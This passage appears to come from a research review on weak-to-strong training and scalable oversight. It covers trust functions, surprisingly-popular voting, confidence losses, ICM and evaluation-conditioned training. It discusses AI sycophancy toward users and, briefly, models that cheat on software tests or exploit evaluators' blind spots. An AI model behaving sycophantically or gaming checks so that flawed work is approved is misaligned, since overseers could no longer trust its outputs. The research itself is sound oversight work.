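| Chess | Qwen3, 0.6 and 14 | 38.1% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 39.9% |

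Trusted labels did better than confident ones in every row, though by only one point in mathematics. They did almost as well as correct labels on knowledge questions, but much worse than correct labels in chess with OLMo2.

In the last row, trusted labels did better than correct labels for randomly chosen puzzles. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept the trusted puzzles but replaced the supervisor's moves with the official solutions, the student scored 43.6%, almost the same as before. So the advantage came mainly from which puzzles the trust function selected. It tended to select easier ones, which partly recreates the clean difficulty split. Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, though, because the largest student scored only 35.9% when trained on random labels for puzzles of the same difficulty.

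### Trusted labels on the hardest problems

The trust function did badly on the olympiad problems, which come closest to the limit of what people can check. With the smallest mathematics supervisor, it kept 416 answers. About 80% of the kept answers to the easiest problems were right. The two hardest groups made up two thirds of the pool but supplied only 51 of the kept answers, and only 10 of those were right. The trust function protected the student mostly by leaving out the hard problems.

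Uzunoğlu and colleagues also describe a way to choose a cutoff from a small sample of correctly labelled target problems. If a share *r* of the *n* sampled labels above a cutoff is wrong, they estimate an upper limit for the true error rate:

r + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

For a cutoff fixed in advance, the true rate exceeds this limit with probability at most δ. They set δ to 0.1 and looked for the cutoff that kept the most labels with a limit of at most 10%. In chess, about 470 of the 3,000 labelled puzzles were above the cutoff they found. With that many puzzles, the square root adds 4.9 points, so at most about 5% of the 470 labels could be wrong if the limit was to stay within 10%. This cutoff kept only 16.1% of the unlabelled pool.

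The guarantee is weaker than it looks because the cutoff was chosen as the best of 3,000. None of the cutoffs met the target after a correction for that choice, though the error rate on other puzzles still stayed below 10%.

None of these experiments tested a supervisor known to be confidently and systematically wrong. All the supervisors were small language models, and nobody measured whether their mistakes followed a pattern. Most results suggest the mistakes were easy to average out. The smallest chess supervisor solved 6.9% of the test puzzles, yet a student trained on a random selection of its labels solved 38.1%.

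In one worrying exception, a Gemma model with 1 billion parameters supervised a Llama model with 8 billion on MATH problems. The Llama model scored 45.8% before training, 43.0% after training on random labels, and 41.3% after training on the most confident ones. With trusted labels it reached 51.1%, close to the 51.7% with correct labels. Mistakes among the most confident labels could explain why they did the most harm, but Uzunoğlu and colleagues don't report how many of those labels were wrong.

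In principle, a trust function can catch confident mistakes, because it is trained on whether the supervisor's answers were right, not on how sure the supervisor was. This works only if the supervisor made the same kind of mistake on the questions with known answers. Suppose the developer can verify only short programs, where the tests catch every bug. A reviewer who goes by the tests is always right about these, so the trust function would have no examples of that reviewer's mistakes and would probably rate the reviewer's labels on long programs as reliable too, even if the tests miss bugs there.

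The signs of a mistake may also differ between tasks. A trust function trained on chess had an AUROC of 0.56 on knowledge questions, barely better than chance. Developers can't record a human overseer's internal state as they can a model's, so the method would need different inputs for people. Uzunoğlu and colleagues leave noisy human labels to future work.

### Asking people what others will say

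When several people label the same problem, a developer can sometimes recover the correct answer even when most of them are wrong. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes asking each person for their own answer and a prediction of how many others will give each answer. The developer then chooses the "surprisingly popular" answer, which is the one that is more popular than people predicted.

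A standard example, which *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) also uses, is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes because it is a large, famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose that 65% say yes and predict, on average, that 80% of people will agree with them. The other 35% say no, but they know how tempting the wrong answer is and predict that 71% will say yes. The average prediction is then

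0.65 × 80% + 0.35 × 71% ≈ 77%

Only 65% actually said yes, so "yes" is less popular than predicted and "no" is more popular. The rule picks "no", which is right.

The rule works because people's predictions of the vote allow for both possibilities. Suppose everyone understands that 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital and 65% would say yes if it weren't. Someone who isn't certain which is true will predict a figure between the two. The actual vote will then be above the predictions if Philadelphia is the capital and below them if it isn't. This works even when most people are wrong, as long as "yes" is a more common answer when it is true than when it is false.

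Prelec and colleagues prove that choosing the most popular answer, or the one people are most confident in, can fail under the same assumptions that make their rule work. They tested the rule on questions about state capitals and general knowledge, dermatologists' diagnoses and the prices of artworks. According to MIT News, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting and 24.2% fewer than voting weighted by confidence. Both figures are for the chosen answers, not for a model trained on them.

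The rule depends on several conditions that a labelling project might not meet:

- People have to answer honestly. *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) points out that the original rule assumes they don't answer strategically. Annotators whose pay depends on agreeing with the majority would have a reason to give the popular answer instead of their own.
- They need a realistic idea of what others will say. *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* notes that people who are right but outnumbered often know that many others don't know the answer. That is plausible for state capitals, but perhaps less so for an unfamiliar proof.
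- There have to be enough of them. With 11 people drawn at random from the Philadelphia example, the rule would pick the right answer about 80% of the time, and a majority vote would do so about 15% of the time. With 101 people, the rule would be right more than 99% of the time. Few developers can afford that many expert reviewers for each program.

Predictions are also harder to collect when people rank several answers instead of choosing one. Four answers can be ordered in 24 ways, and ten in more than 3.6 million, so nobody could predict how often each order will occur. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* therefore asks people to predict only a single top answer or a single ranking.

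A developer could also use the rule to leave out every problem on which the surprisingly popular answer differs from the majority's. This would catch a hidden bug if a few reviewers noticed it and expected the others to miss it. But if every reviewer relies on the tests and expects the others to do the same, they all approve a program that passes and predict unanimous approval, whether or not the program works. Neither answer is more popular than predicted, so a wrong label stays in the training data.

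## Training a model to overrule its labels

A developer can keep doubtful labels instead of discarding them, and let the student model give answers that differ from them. The developer can also collect no labels and have the model label the problems itself. Both approaches assume that the model already represents the right answers and that the truth is salient, meaning that it is more prominent in the model than rival patterns such as what people would say.

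### A loss that allows disagreement

In ordinary fine-tuning, every label pulls the student towards the supervisor's answer. Burns and colleagues weakened that pull with an auxiliary confidence loss:

loss = (1 − α) · CE(f, w) + α · CE(f, s)

Here *f* is the probability that the student gives to "yes", *w* is the probability that the weak supervisor gives to it, and *s* is the student's own verdict, which is *f* rounded to 0 or 1. CE is cross-entropy, the usual negative-logarithm loss extended to labels that are themselves probabilities. The formula is equivalent to ordinary training on a blended label:

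target = (1 − α)w + αs

Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.7, the student gives it 0.2, and α is 0.75. The student's verdict is 0, so the target is 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0, or 0.175. Ordinary training would pull the student up towards 0.7, but this loss pulls it down slightly. Even if the supervisor gave "yes" a probability of 1, the target would be only 0.25, which is still a "no".

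When α is above one half and the student's predictions are rounded at 0.5, the target always falls on the same side of 0.5 as the student's prediction, so a label can't directly reverse that prediction. The labels have the most influence at the start of training, because Burns and colleagues raised α from 0 over the first 20%, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. For the largest students, α passed one half about 13% of the way through training.

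Burns and colleagues didn't fix the cutoff for rounding at 0.5, but set it in each batch so that exactly half of the student's verdicts were "yes", because their datasets had equal numbers of each answer. For uneven datasets, they suggest estimating the share of "yes" answers from the supervisor's labels, which could reintroduce a systematic error. The reviewer who goes by the tests approves all 1,000 programs, so a cutoff chosen to match would make the student approve all of them too.

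The loss worked very well on language tasks when the student was much stronger than its supervisor. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. GPT-4 trained this way on labels from a GPT-2-level model performed nearly as well as GPT-3.5. Smaller students did slightly worse with the loss than with ordinary fine-tuning.

Most of the improvement came from students copying fewer of their supervisors' mistakes. In a handful of cases, students were right more often than they agreed with their training labels. The confidence loss also made results depend less on when training stopped. When the gap between supervisor and student was large, stopping when the student actually performed best, instead of when it best fit the weak labels, added 15 points of PGR with ordinary training but only about 5 with the confidence loss.

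Other methods worked better outside the language tasks. In chess, Burns and colleagues trained three increasingly large students in sequence, each on labels from the model before it. For the ChatGPT preference data, they first trained the student to predict the text of the conversations and replies, without showing it which replies people preferred. They intended this to make the task more salient, and it raised PGR by about 10 to 20 points.

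### When the student is sure of the mistake

The confidence loss reinforces whichever answer the student already rates as more likely, because the formula doesn't include the correct answer. Suppose a student shares the overseer's mistake and gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.8. If the overseer labels that answer "yes", the target is 1. If a more careful overseer labels it "no", the target is still 0.75, so the student keeps its mistake. The same mechanism helps a student keep a correct answer when the label is wrong.

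The loss had little effect when the prompt contained the weak label, with an average PGR of 0.046. This may be because students could learn to copy the label while α was still low. Their own verdicts would then match the label, and the loss would reinforce it.

The method works only if the student tends to answer correctly on the problems the overseer gets wrong before its own predictions start to outweigh the labels. This was plausible when the supervisor was a small model, because the student was unlikely to share that model's mistakes. It is less plausible for a misconception that appeared thousands of times in the student's pretraining data. Uzunoğlu and colleagues cite a 2021 finding that confidently wrong weak labels can completely destabilise a student's learning when the data differ from the supervisor's training data.

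Xu and colleagues tested a loss that adapts to the supervisor's confidence. When the supervisor is unsure, the loss uses reverse cross-entropy, which swaps the roles of label and prediction. A label near one half then has little effect on the student, whereas ordinary cross-entropy would push the student's prediction towards one half. This helps if the supervisor is unsure about the examples it gets wrong, so the method has the same weakness as filtering labels by confidence.

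One result from Burns and colleagues suggests a less demanding approach. They trained linear probes on the strong model's final internal state using correct labels, and the probes averaged 72% accuracy on a subset of the language tasks. When they first fine-tuned the model on weak labels and then trained the probes on correct ones, the average rose to 78%, which suggests that training on faulty labels had made the truth easier to read from the model. A model fine-tuned entirely on correct labels averaged 82%. A developer using this approach needs some correct labels to find the truth in the model, but the truth doesn't have to be the most salient pattern there.

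### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, dispense with the overseer's labels altogether. (Wen also led the earlier study of evaluators misled by RLHF.) Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization or ICM, has a pretrained model search for a set of labels that fit together, and then fine-tunes the model on them. The search tries to maximise

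score = c × Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

To calculate the first part, the researchers take each example, put the other examples and their labels into the prompt, and record the probability that the model gives to the example's own label. The sum is high when the model can infer each label from the rest, which suggests that the labels express a single concept. The constant *c*, usually between 20 and 50, sets the weight of this part. The second part counts violations of simple rules, such as that two different answers to a mathematics problem can't both be right. Without such rules, the search can give every example the same label, as it almost always did on one dataset, because identical labels are perfectly predictable.

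Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four statements: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse of each. The rules allow only one statement in each opposing pair to be true. Marking honesty and correct code as more harmless is coherent, but so is marking lying and cheating as more harmless. Both sets of labels follow the rules, so the choice between them depends on the model's existing concept of "harmless".

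There are far too many possible sets of labels to try them all, so the search proceeds one example at a time:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. Pick another example, which may already have a label, and give it the label the model finds most likely given the rest.
3. Resolve any contradictions by trying the consistent options and keeping the one with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if the score rises. If the score falls by Δ, keep the change anyway with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T shrinks as the search continues.

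The last step helps the search escape from a poor start. With the settings that Wen and colleagues used, the search accepts a drop of 5 points 61% of the time at the first iteration and about 2% at the thousandth. When they started it with every label wrong, accuracy fell only moderately.

The table shows the accuracy of Llama models fine-tuned on different labels. The models judged solutions to math word problems (GSM8K) and answers to questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). They also judged which of two replies is more helpful and harmless (Alpaca) and which of two blog posts a man wrote.

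| Task | Correct labels | Human labels | GPT-4o's labels | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.1% | – | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0% | – | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Alpaca | – | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |
| Blog posts | 80.5% | – | 77.0% | 79.7% |

ICM came within about a point of correct labels and beat the human labels on Alpaca. On the blog posts, five people the researchers recruited were right only about 60% of the time.

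These results are impressive, but they are weaker evidence about systematic human error than they seem. On Alpaca, one person labeled each training comparison, while the correct answer in the test was the majority verdict of four people. ICM therefore predicted the majority verdict better than individual people's labels did. If ICM had corrected a mistake that most people make, the test would have counted it as wrong. On the blog posts, people were close to guessing, which is a different problem from confidently agreeing on a wrong answer.

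TruthfulQA is more relevant because many people believe the wrong answers. But people often correct common misconceptions in writing, so a model may have learned from its training text that these beliefs are false. The training text would contain no such corrections for a mistake that no one has noticed.

Wen and colleagues also compared ICM's labels with correct labels that they had randomly corrupted to the same accuracy. ICM's labels always led to substantially better results when used in prompts. In the addition experiments by Lee and colleagues, by contrast, a model's own mistakes did more damage than random ones. The results may differ because ICM's labels only had to convey a concept the model already understood, and random errors make a concept harder to recognise from the few hundred examples that fit in a prompt. Lee's models were learning a skill and could learn their own mistakes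 as part of it.

In a larger test, the researchers had the pretrained model behind Claude 4 Sonnet label 5,000 comparisons between replies. They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train an assistant. On average, this assistant scored as well as one trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. Another reward model did the scoring, so the result is good evidence that ICM is practical but weaker evidence that its assistant makes fewer mistakes than the one trained with human labels.

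### Coherent mistakes

ICM fails when the model has no reason to think of the concept the developer has in mind. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. They asked the model only which poem was better, and ICM was no more accurate than guessing.

A more dangerous failure can occur if the model has a coherent concept but the wrong one. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to each of 1,000 correct labels given the other correct labels, and 0.97 to each label an overseer would give, given the overseer's other labels. If neither set contains contradictions, the log probabilities sum to about −105 for the correct labels and −30 for the overseer's. The search would favour the overseer's labels even though the overseer hadn't labelled anything.

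This could easily happen with program reviews, since it is probably easier for a model to predict which programs pass their tests than which have hidden bugs. Wen and colleagues argue that mutual predictability helps ICM avoid the irrelevant features that mislead CCS, but it helps only if the truth is easier to predict than the alternatives. Training without human labels removes one source of human error, but the model still has whatever it learned about human opinion in pretraining.

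### Getting most of the gain from prompts

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (2026), examined which parts of ICM contributed to its performance. In their simplest comparison, putting examples with random labels into the prompt recovered 53% to 93% of the gap between a prompt with no examples and one with many correctly labelled examples. On Alpaca, a single example with a random label came within one percentage point of using correct labels. So a large part of the improvement on these tasks comes from showing the model what kind of question it is answering.

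The researchers then tried bootstrapped prompting. The model first labeled some examples with no help. The researchers put eight of those examples and their labels into a prompt, half marked true and half false, and had the model label a new batch. They used labels from that batch in a prompt with 32 or 128 examples. Between rounds, they resolved any contradictions by keeping the answer the model was most confident in.

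With this correction, bootstrapping recovered 83% to 100% of the gap in prompting. Fine-tuning on such labels recovered 91% to 99% of the gap between an untrained model and one trained on correct labels. Bootstrapping was also much faster than ICM. It labelled 1,000 examples with the longest prompts in about 40 minutes, while ICM took hours to label 256 with a model of the same size.

Shrivastava and colleagues had trouble reproducing ICM. With the published code and original settings, the accuracy of their Alpaca labels reached about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search finished. Other researchers told them of similar problems. A developer without correct answers to compare against wouldn't know when to stop the search.

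They also found that the consistency rule for TruthfulQA used the true labels. It required all the false answers to a question to receive the same label, so a model that could tell one was false could label the others correctly without knowing anything about them. This leak probably doesn't explain the whole result, since Wen and colleagues found that removing the rule lowered accuracy only moderately.

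The unsupervised methods' near-match with training on correct labels also depended on small training sets. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the sets from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, training on correct labels improved accuracy by roughly ten points. The unsupervised methods improved less, usually not at all, and some fell nearly to chance. The researchers suggest that the model learned something new from the larger sets, whereas bootstrapping can only draw out what it had already learned.

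Bootstrapping relies on the model's first guesses leaning towards the truth. If they lean towards a salient human opinion, each round gives the next more examples of that opinion. Shrivastava and colleagues warn that their methods could fail for this reason when people's beliefs are consistent and salient but wrong. In the later tests by Canavan and colleagues, bootstrapped prompting did follow political leaning more closely than accuracy.

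### Telling the model how good the evaluation was

A developer who knows something about the evaluator's weaknesses can tell the model about them. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, add a description of the evaluator to each training prompt. After training, they replace it with a description of a better evaluator that the model never saw in training. They hope the model will learn to attribute the mistakes to the evaluator described in the prompt, and will stop making them when the description changes.

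The first experiment fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on answers to political prompts. Each answer followed one of four editorial profiles: strongly progressive, moderately progressive, moderately conservative or strongly conservative. One group of models was trained with the correct profile in the prompt, one with a randomly chosen profile, and one with no profile. After training, the models in the first two groups were told to answer as they would for an "UNBIASED" evaluator. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether the models treated opposing political requests even-handedly.

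| Model | Even-handed answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 82.0% | 8.7% |
| Trained without profiles | 49.8% | 3.8% |
| Trained with random profiles | 49.4% | 3.5% |
| Trained with correct profiles | 64.8% | 0.5% |

The comparison with random profiles shows that the content of the description mattered, not just the extra text. But the biased training had lowered the model's even-handedness by 32 points, and the correct profiles restored only 15 of them. The task was also favourable because the training data contained bias in both directions, so an unbiased answer lay between the examples. When overseers all approve the same hidden bugs, the data has no examples of the opposite error. Harris and colleagues add that the training answers and the judgements came from closely related models, which may have inflated the gains.

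The second experiment tested sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was right. Harris and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning, with a reward that depended on how suggestible the evaluator was, written here as *s*:

| | Model approves | Model rejects |
|---|---|---|
| User's answer is right | the larger of 1 and *s* | 0 |
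| User's answer is wrong | *s* | 1 |

During training, *s* varied between 0.5 and 1.5, and for one group of models the prompt included its value as a percentage. In the test, the prompt listed this value as 0%. The table shows averages and standard deviations over nine runs with different random seeds.

| Model | False-positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without a label | 47.9 ± 2.3% | 51.5 ± 2.8% |
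| Trained with random labels | 47.6 ± 5.0% | 48.4 ± 5.6% |
| Trained with correct labels | 21.6 ± 15.8% | 73.8 ± 19.3% |

The averages combine two different outcomes. In six runs the model learned to respond strongly to the label, and in the other three it stayed about as sycophantic as it was before training.

The rewards make this test easier than it first appears. Whenever *s* was below 1, rejecting a wrong answer earned more than approving it. If *s* was spread evenly over its range, honest judging earned the higher reward in about half of the training examples, and the label identified that half. The model only had to continue a pattern it had already seen. A model without the label earned the same on average for approving a wrong answer as for rejecting it, so the rewards gave it little incentive to change.

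An overseer near the limit of what people can check can't supply that half, because no available evaluator would reward the right answer on those problems. The developer must also know what to write in the description. A developer who knows that a reviewer judges code by whether it passes the tests can say so, and can later ask the model to answer as it would for a reviewer who finds every bug. If nobody has noticed that the reviewer relies on the tests, the description will leave it out.

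This method can work even if human opinion is highly salient to the model, as long as the model also represents the truth separately and associates it with the better evaluator. The model might instead associate that evaluator with a very careful person, which is the problem Christiano and colleagues raised about better labellers.

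## How well the stand-ins reproduce human mistakes

Researchers who study mistaken overseers usually use labels from a small model, a rule, an invented character or people working under a handicap instead of real overseers, because they then know the right answers and can run many experiments cheaply. We can learn about human oversight from their results only if these stand-ins make mistakes the way people do. Near the limit of what they can check, people are sometimes sure of wrong answers, often make the same mistakes as one another, and do worse as problems get harder. A capable student may also be able to predict their mistakes easily.

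### Measuring whether two models share mistakes

Most of the experiments use small models, so it matters how a small model's mistakes relate to the student's. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of this called CAPA. Raw agreement would be misleading, because two accurate models agree often even if their mistakes are unrelated. If each is right on 90% of yes/no questions, they agree on about 82% by chance. CAPA corrects for this:

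similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models give the same answer if each picks an option at random according to its own probabilities. For questions with *n* options,

chance agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(n − 1)

where a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the right answer. The formula adds the chance that both are right to the chance that both pick the same wrong option. Suppose that two models each average 0.6 on questions with four options. Chance agreement is then about 41%, so if they actually agree 65% of the time, their similarity is 0.40. A similarity of 0 means that they agree no more than chance predicts.

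Goel and colleagues then ran weak-to-strong experiments on 15 of the language tasks that Burns and colleagues had used. They paired four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion, and trained the students with the confidence loss. The more similar a supervisor was to its student before training, the less the student improved, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and improvement.

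Much of that correlation comes from accuracy. A student that starts far behind its supervisor disagrees with it more and has more to gain. With the accuracy gap held constant, the correlation was −0.35, so similarity explained only about 12% of the remaining variation. Goel and colleagues note that they can't show causation without a way to make a model less similar to another while keeping it equally capable.

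On average, the students were right 75.1% of the time before training and 82.5% afterwards. Their supervisors were right 79.2% of the time, and the same strong models reached 86.3% when trained on correct labels. This gives a PGR of about 0.46.

Comparing the student with the same model trained on correct labels also helps to separate the mistakes it copied from those it would have made anyway. The agreement figures from Burns and colleagues couldn't do this. On questions that the supervisor got wrong and the model trained on correct labels got right, the student was right 71.9% of the time. The tasks had only two possible answers, so the student gave the supervisor's wrong answer on the other 28.1%. Some of these cases may be chance differences between two training runs. But the student was trained with the confidence loss, which reduces copying, so ordinary fine-tuning might produce more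 of them.

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' written answers without seeing the correct ones. Even after controlling for accuracy, they found that every judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own. For example, a large Qwen model rated 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the small Qwen model scored 41% on the multiple-choice version of the questions and the Llama model scored 51%. A model that stands in for a human judge will therefore tend to approve the mistakes it would make itself, which may not be the ones people would approve.

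Among 130 models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same pattern in a separate collection of test results. When two models in that collection were both wrong, they gave the same answer about 60% of the time. This rate was higher for more accurate pairs, and about two percentage points higher for pairs from the same company.

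If the pattern in the weak-to-strong experiments extends to people, a human overseer whose mistakes differ from the student's should be a better teacher than an equally accurate small model. But CAPA measures whether the student gives the same answers as the supervisor before training, not whether it could predict the supervisor's mistakes. A student that never makes a certain human mistake by itself might still know exactly when a person would make it. It would have low similarity to the overseer but could easily learn to imitate them.

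### Comparing people's mistakes with models'

Direct comparisons between people's mistakes and language models' mistakes have had mixed results. Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025), in *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, collected 3,202 exam questions with four options, each answered by at least 50 students. They gave the questions to Llama and Qwen models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and checked which wrong options each model chose. A model choosing among the wrong options at random would pick the students' most common wrong answer a third of the time.

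The models favored some of the same mistakes as the students, but the extent of the overlap depended on how it was measured. When the models were given all four options and answered with a letter, they picked the students' most common mistake 49% to 59% of the time. When the researchers instead measured the probability each model assigned to the text of each option by itself, the figure was only 39% to 44%.

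A Llama model with 8 billion parameters got 60.7% of the questions right when it answered by letter, close to the students' average of 60.5%. When it was wrong, it chose the students' most common wrong option 51% of the time. Even a perfect stand-in might not score 100% on this measure, because students don't always choose that option either. Still, a model can match people's accuracy while making many mistakes that few people make.

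When larger models were wrong, they were slightly more likely to give the students' most common wrong answer, but they were wrong much less often. The smallest Qwen model gave that answer on about 29% of all questions, and the largest on about 8%. A small model therefore reproduces more of the students' mistakes, but it also makes many others.

The overlap may be greater in everyday reasoning. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compared people with a range of language models on short problems about ordinary situations, and found that changing a single word could raise or lower the accuracy of both. In 15 of 22 combinations of topic and question format, one 12-billion-parameter model's answers correlated with individual people's answers as strongly as people's answers correlated with each other's.

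The overlap was weaker on harder puzzles. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) compared existing answers from more than 1,700 people with those of two open reasoning models, one of them run at three levels of effort. The puzzles came from ARC-AGI-1, which is unrelated to the ARC science questions. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

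People and models mostly found different puzzles hard. Across 400 puzzles, the rank correlation between people's success rates and the models' was only 0.30 to 0.34. Between the four sets of model results, it was 0.49 to 0.82. Three of those sets came from the same model, which makes the higher figures less surprising. Random variation in the success rates probably lowered all these correlations somewhat.

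When people and models failed, they often failed in similar ways. In one puzzle, the rule is to colour the least common shape red and all the others blue. The most common human mistake was to colour the rightmost shape red, which fits the first two examples but not the third. Mistakes of this kind, where the solver bases a decision on the wrong feature, made up 45% of the human errors that the researchers could explain and 43% to 64% of the models'.

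To explain an error, LeGris and colleagues had a language model make a few edits to a program that solves the puzzle, and kept the edited program if it produced exactly the wrong answer that a person or model had given. They found such a program for about half of the people's errors and 51% to 63% of the models'. The edited programs were simpler than the correct ones, even after the researchers allowed for the method's tendency to shorten programs. This suggests that many human mistakes follow a rule. It doesn't suggest that a student could predict them, because the search started from the wrong answer, which a student would have to work out from the puzzle.

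LeGris and colleagues also trained classifiers to tell human errors from model errors using the edits. The classifiers' AUROC was 0.65 to 0.69 for all the models together, but only 0.57 to 0.63, not reliably better than guessing, for the two sets of results that were more accurate than people. More capable models may therefore make mistakes that look more human, but still make them on different problems than people do. A small model that stands in for an overseer can likewise make realistic mistakes on different problems than the overseer would.

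### What each stand-in leaves out

| Stand-in | Confident mistakes | Mistakes shared between labellers | Worse on problems people find hard | Predictable by the student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | Few, if it is well calibrated | Shares some with people | Only weakly | Probably less than a person |
| Labels flipped by a rule | None, unless the experimenter adds confidence | All, for labellers with the same rule | Only if the rule depends on difficulty | As easily as the rule itself |
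| Invented character | Always certain | Usually only one labeller | Only if the rule depends on difficulty | Easily, since the prompt names the character |
| Workers short of time | Some, though they know they rushed | Some | Yes | Human, but partly caused by haste |
| Non-experts | Some | Yes, where they share a misconception | Yes, but their limit is lower | Human |

Small models at least make mistakes that nobody designed. Burns and colleagues point out that most methods for removing bias from training data assume the developer knows what the bias is, such as poor performance on a particular minority group. The developer doesn't know this for a small model's labels, or for a real overseer's. But the problems that are hard for a small model aren't reliably the ones that are hard for people, as Kordi and colleagues also found. Student models have also had little practice at predicting small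 models, whereas they have been trained on a great deal of human writing.

Flipping labels by a rule lets an experimenter control how easily the student can learn the mistakes. That makes it the best way to test whether error structure matters, but the result depends on the chosen rule. Burns and colleagues note that it is trivial to choose mistakes that students generalise well from, such as random noise, but that these are very unlike the human mistakes they ultimately want to study.

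Bob, the invented character in Mallen and colleagues' "quirky" models, comes closer to a person with a mistaken belief. However, he applies his rules, such as taking the largest city for the capital, to both easy and hard questions, while a real overseer would get the easy ones right. His name in the prompt also gives the model a cue for when his mistakes will occur.

Workers under a time limit make real human mistakes on problems they find hard, but some of those mistakes would disappear if they had another ten minutes. An overseer at the limit of their competence can spend all day checking a broken program and still approve it. They may also be more confident in the result than someone who knows they had to rush.

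A stand-in can match people's accuracy, and how much their errors overlap with those of other labellers, yet still affect the student differently. Li and Cai prove this for a student that learns by linear projection. With both measures fixed, the student's error can generally fall anywhere between what it would be with perfect labels and that amount plus the supervisor's whole error. In the earlier example, where the supervisors' average error was 5 and the student's blind spot added 2, the student could end up with any error from 2 to 7. Its error depends on which of the supervisor's mistakes that particular student can represent, so an experimenter would have to measure that too.

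### Answers the student may already have read

The choice of test questions can also make the results look too good. Researchers need questions with known answers, and those answers often appear in text that a language model could have been pretrained on. Burns and colleagues call this pretraining leakage. They think GPT-4's pretraining data very likely contained simple science questions like those in SciQ, at least in some form.

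Suppose a small model labels a true statement about photosynthesis as false. If the student has read hundreds of correct explanations of photosynthesis, it has a strong reason to disagree with the label. The other labels only need to make clear that the task is to judge whether statements are true. Now suppose the statement is about a flaw in a new kind of program that no person has understood. The student may have learned enough to detect the flaw, but it has never read a correct explanation, so getting it to judge the statement correctly may be much harder.

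Leakage is especially likely to hide the effect of systematic human mistakes. As with TruthfulQA, experimenters can study only misconceptions that somebody has already recognised, and people have usually corrected those in writing.

Burns and colleagues suspect that leakage helps prompting more than fine-tuning, because a prompt works best when it resembles text the model has seen. If they are right, their finding that the largest models do well with only five weakly labelled examples is less encouraging. Methods that use prompts, without human labels, to draw out a model's knowledge may have the same problem. Burns and colleagues also acknowledge possible leakage in their experiment on the ChatGPT preference data, because before training the student on weak labels, they trained it on replies that people or stronger models might have written.

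Burns and colleagues ran a test with images to show that leakage can't explain everything. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. It labelled photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection sorted into 1,000 categories. The students used DINO models, which learn to represent images without labels. The researchers kept those representations fixed, trained only a linear classifier on top using AlexNet's labels for 40,000 photographs, and tested it on another 10,000.

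AlexNet itself was right 56.6% of the time. The students did better:

| DINO model | Trained on AlexNet's labels | Trained on correct labels | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 60.7% | 63.7% | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/8 | 64.2% | 74.9% | 0.42 |

The students had never seen a category label before this training, so they weren't recalling answers. This is good evidence that weak labels can draw out knowledge a model acquired without seeing labels. The stronger student gained more points, but a smaller share of the points it could have gained.

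The test is less informative about systematic mistakes. AlexNet's wrong labels may be spread across so many of the 1,000 categories that the right category is still the most common label for a given kind of image, much like the random answers in the addition experiments by Lee and colleagues. A linear classifier on fixed representations may also be unable to imitate many of AlexNet's mistakes. And the categories are ordinary human ones, such as kinds of animal, so the experiment doesn't test knowledge that people lack.

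Lee's addition models avoid leakage in another way, because the researchers trained them from scratch and gave them no correct answers to long sums. But those models lacked the broad knowledge that gives a pretrained student its advantage over an overseer. An ideal test would give a capable pretrained student questions whose answers nobody had published before it was trained.

### Non-experts, experts and schoolchildren

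Burns and colleagues compare their setup to sandwiching, in which non-experts supervise a model and experts grade the result. The design is called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of the two groups. Cotra proposed it in 2021, and Bowman and colleagues took it up in 2022.

Sandwiching uses real people who have reached a real limit, and the experts' grades show where the non-experts went wrong. But experts can only grade problems they can judge themselves, and they are far from perfect on the hardest questions. If they share a misconception with the non-experts, they will grade the mistake as correct. Most expert knowledge is also written down, so leakage remains a problem.

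Burns and colleagues suggest a more extreme version in which third graders, aged eight or nine, supervise the strongest models, to see whether the results look broadly like those with small models. If they do, the differences between small models and people might matter less than the researchers fear. Children have real misconceptions, and adults can agree on the answers to questions far beyond them. However, a strong model's training data most likely contains the right answers to those questions, and adults have written a great deal about children's mistakes. Both recovering the truth and imitating the child might therefore be easy for the model, and the experiment would show which one training favours.

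The most direct test would train a strong model on non-experts' labels for problems that are too hard for them, then check which of their mistakes it copied. Several experiments come close:

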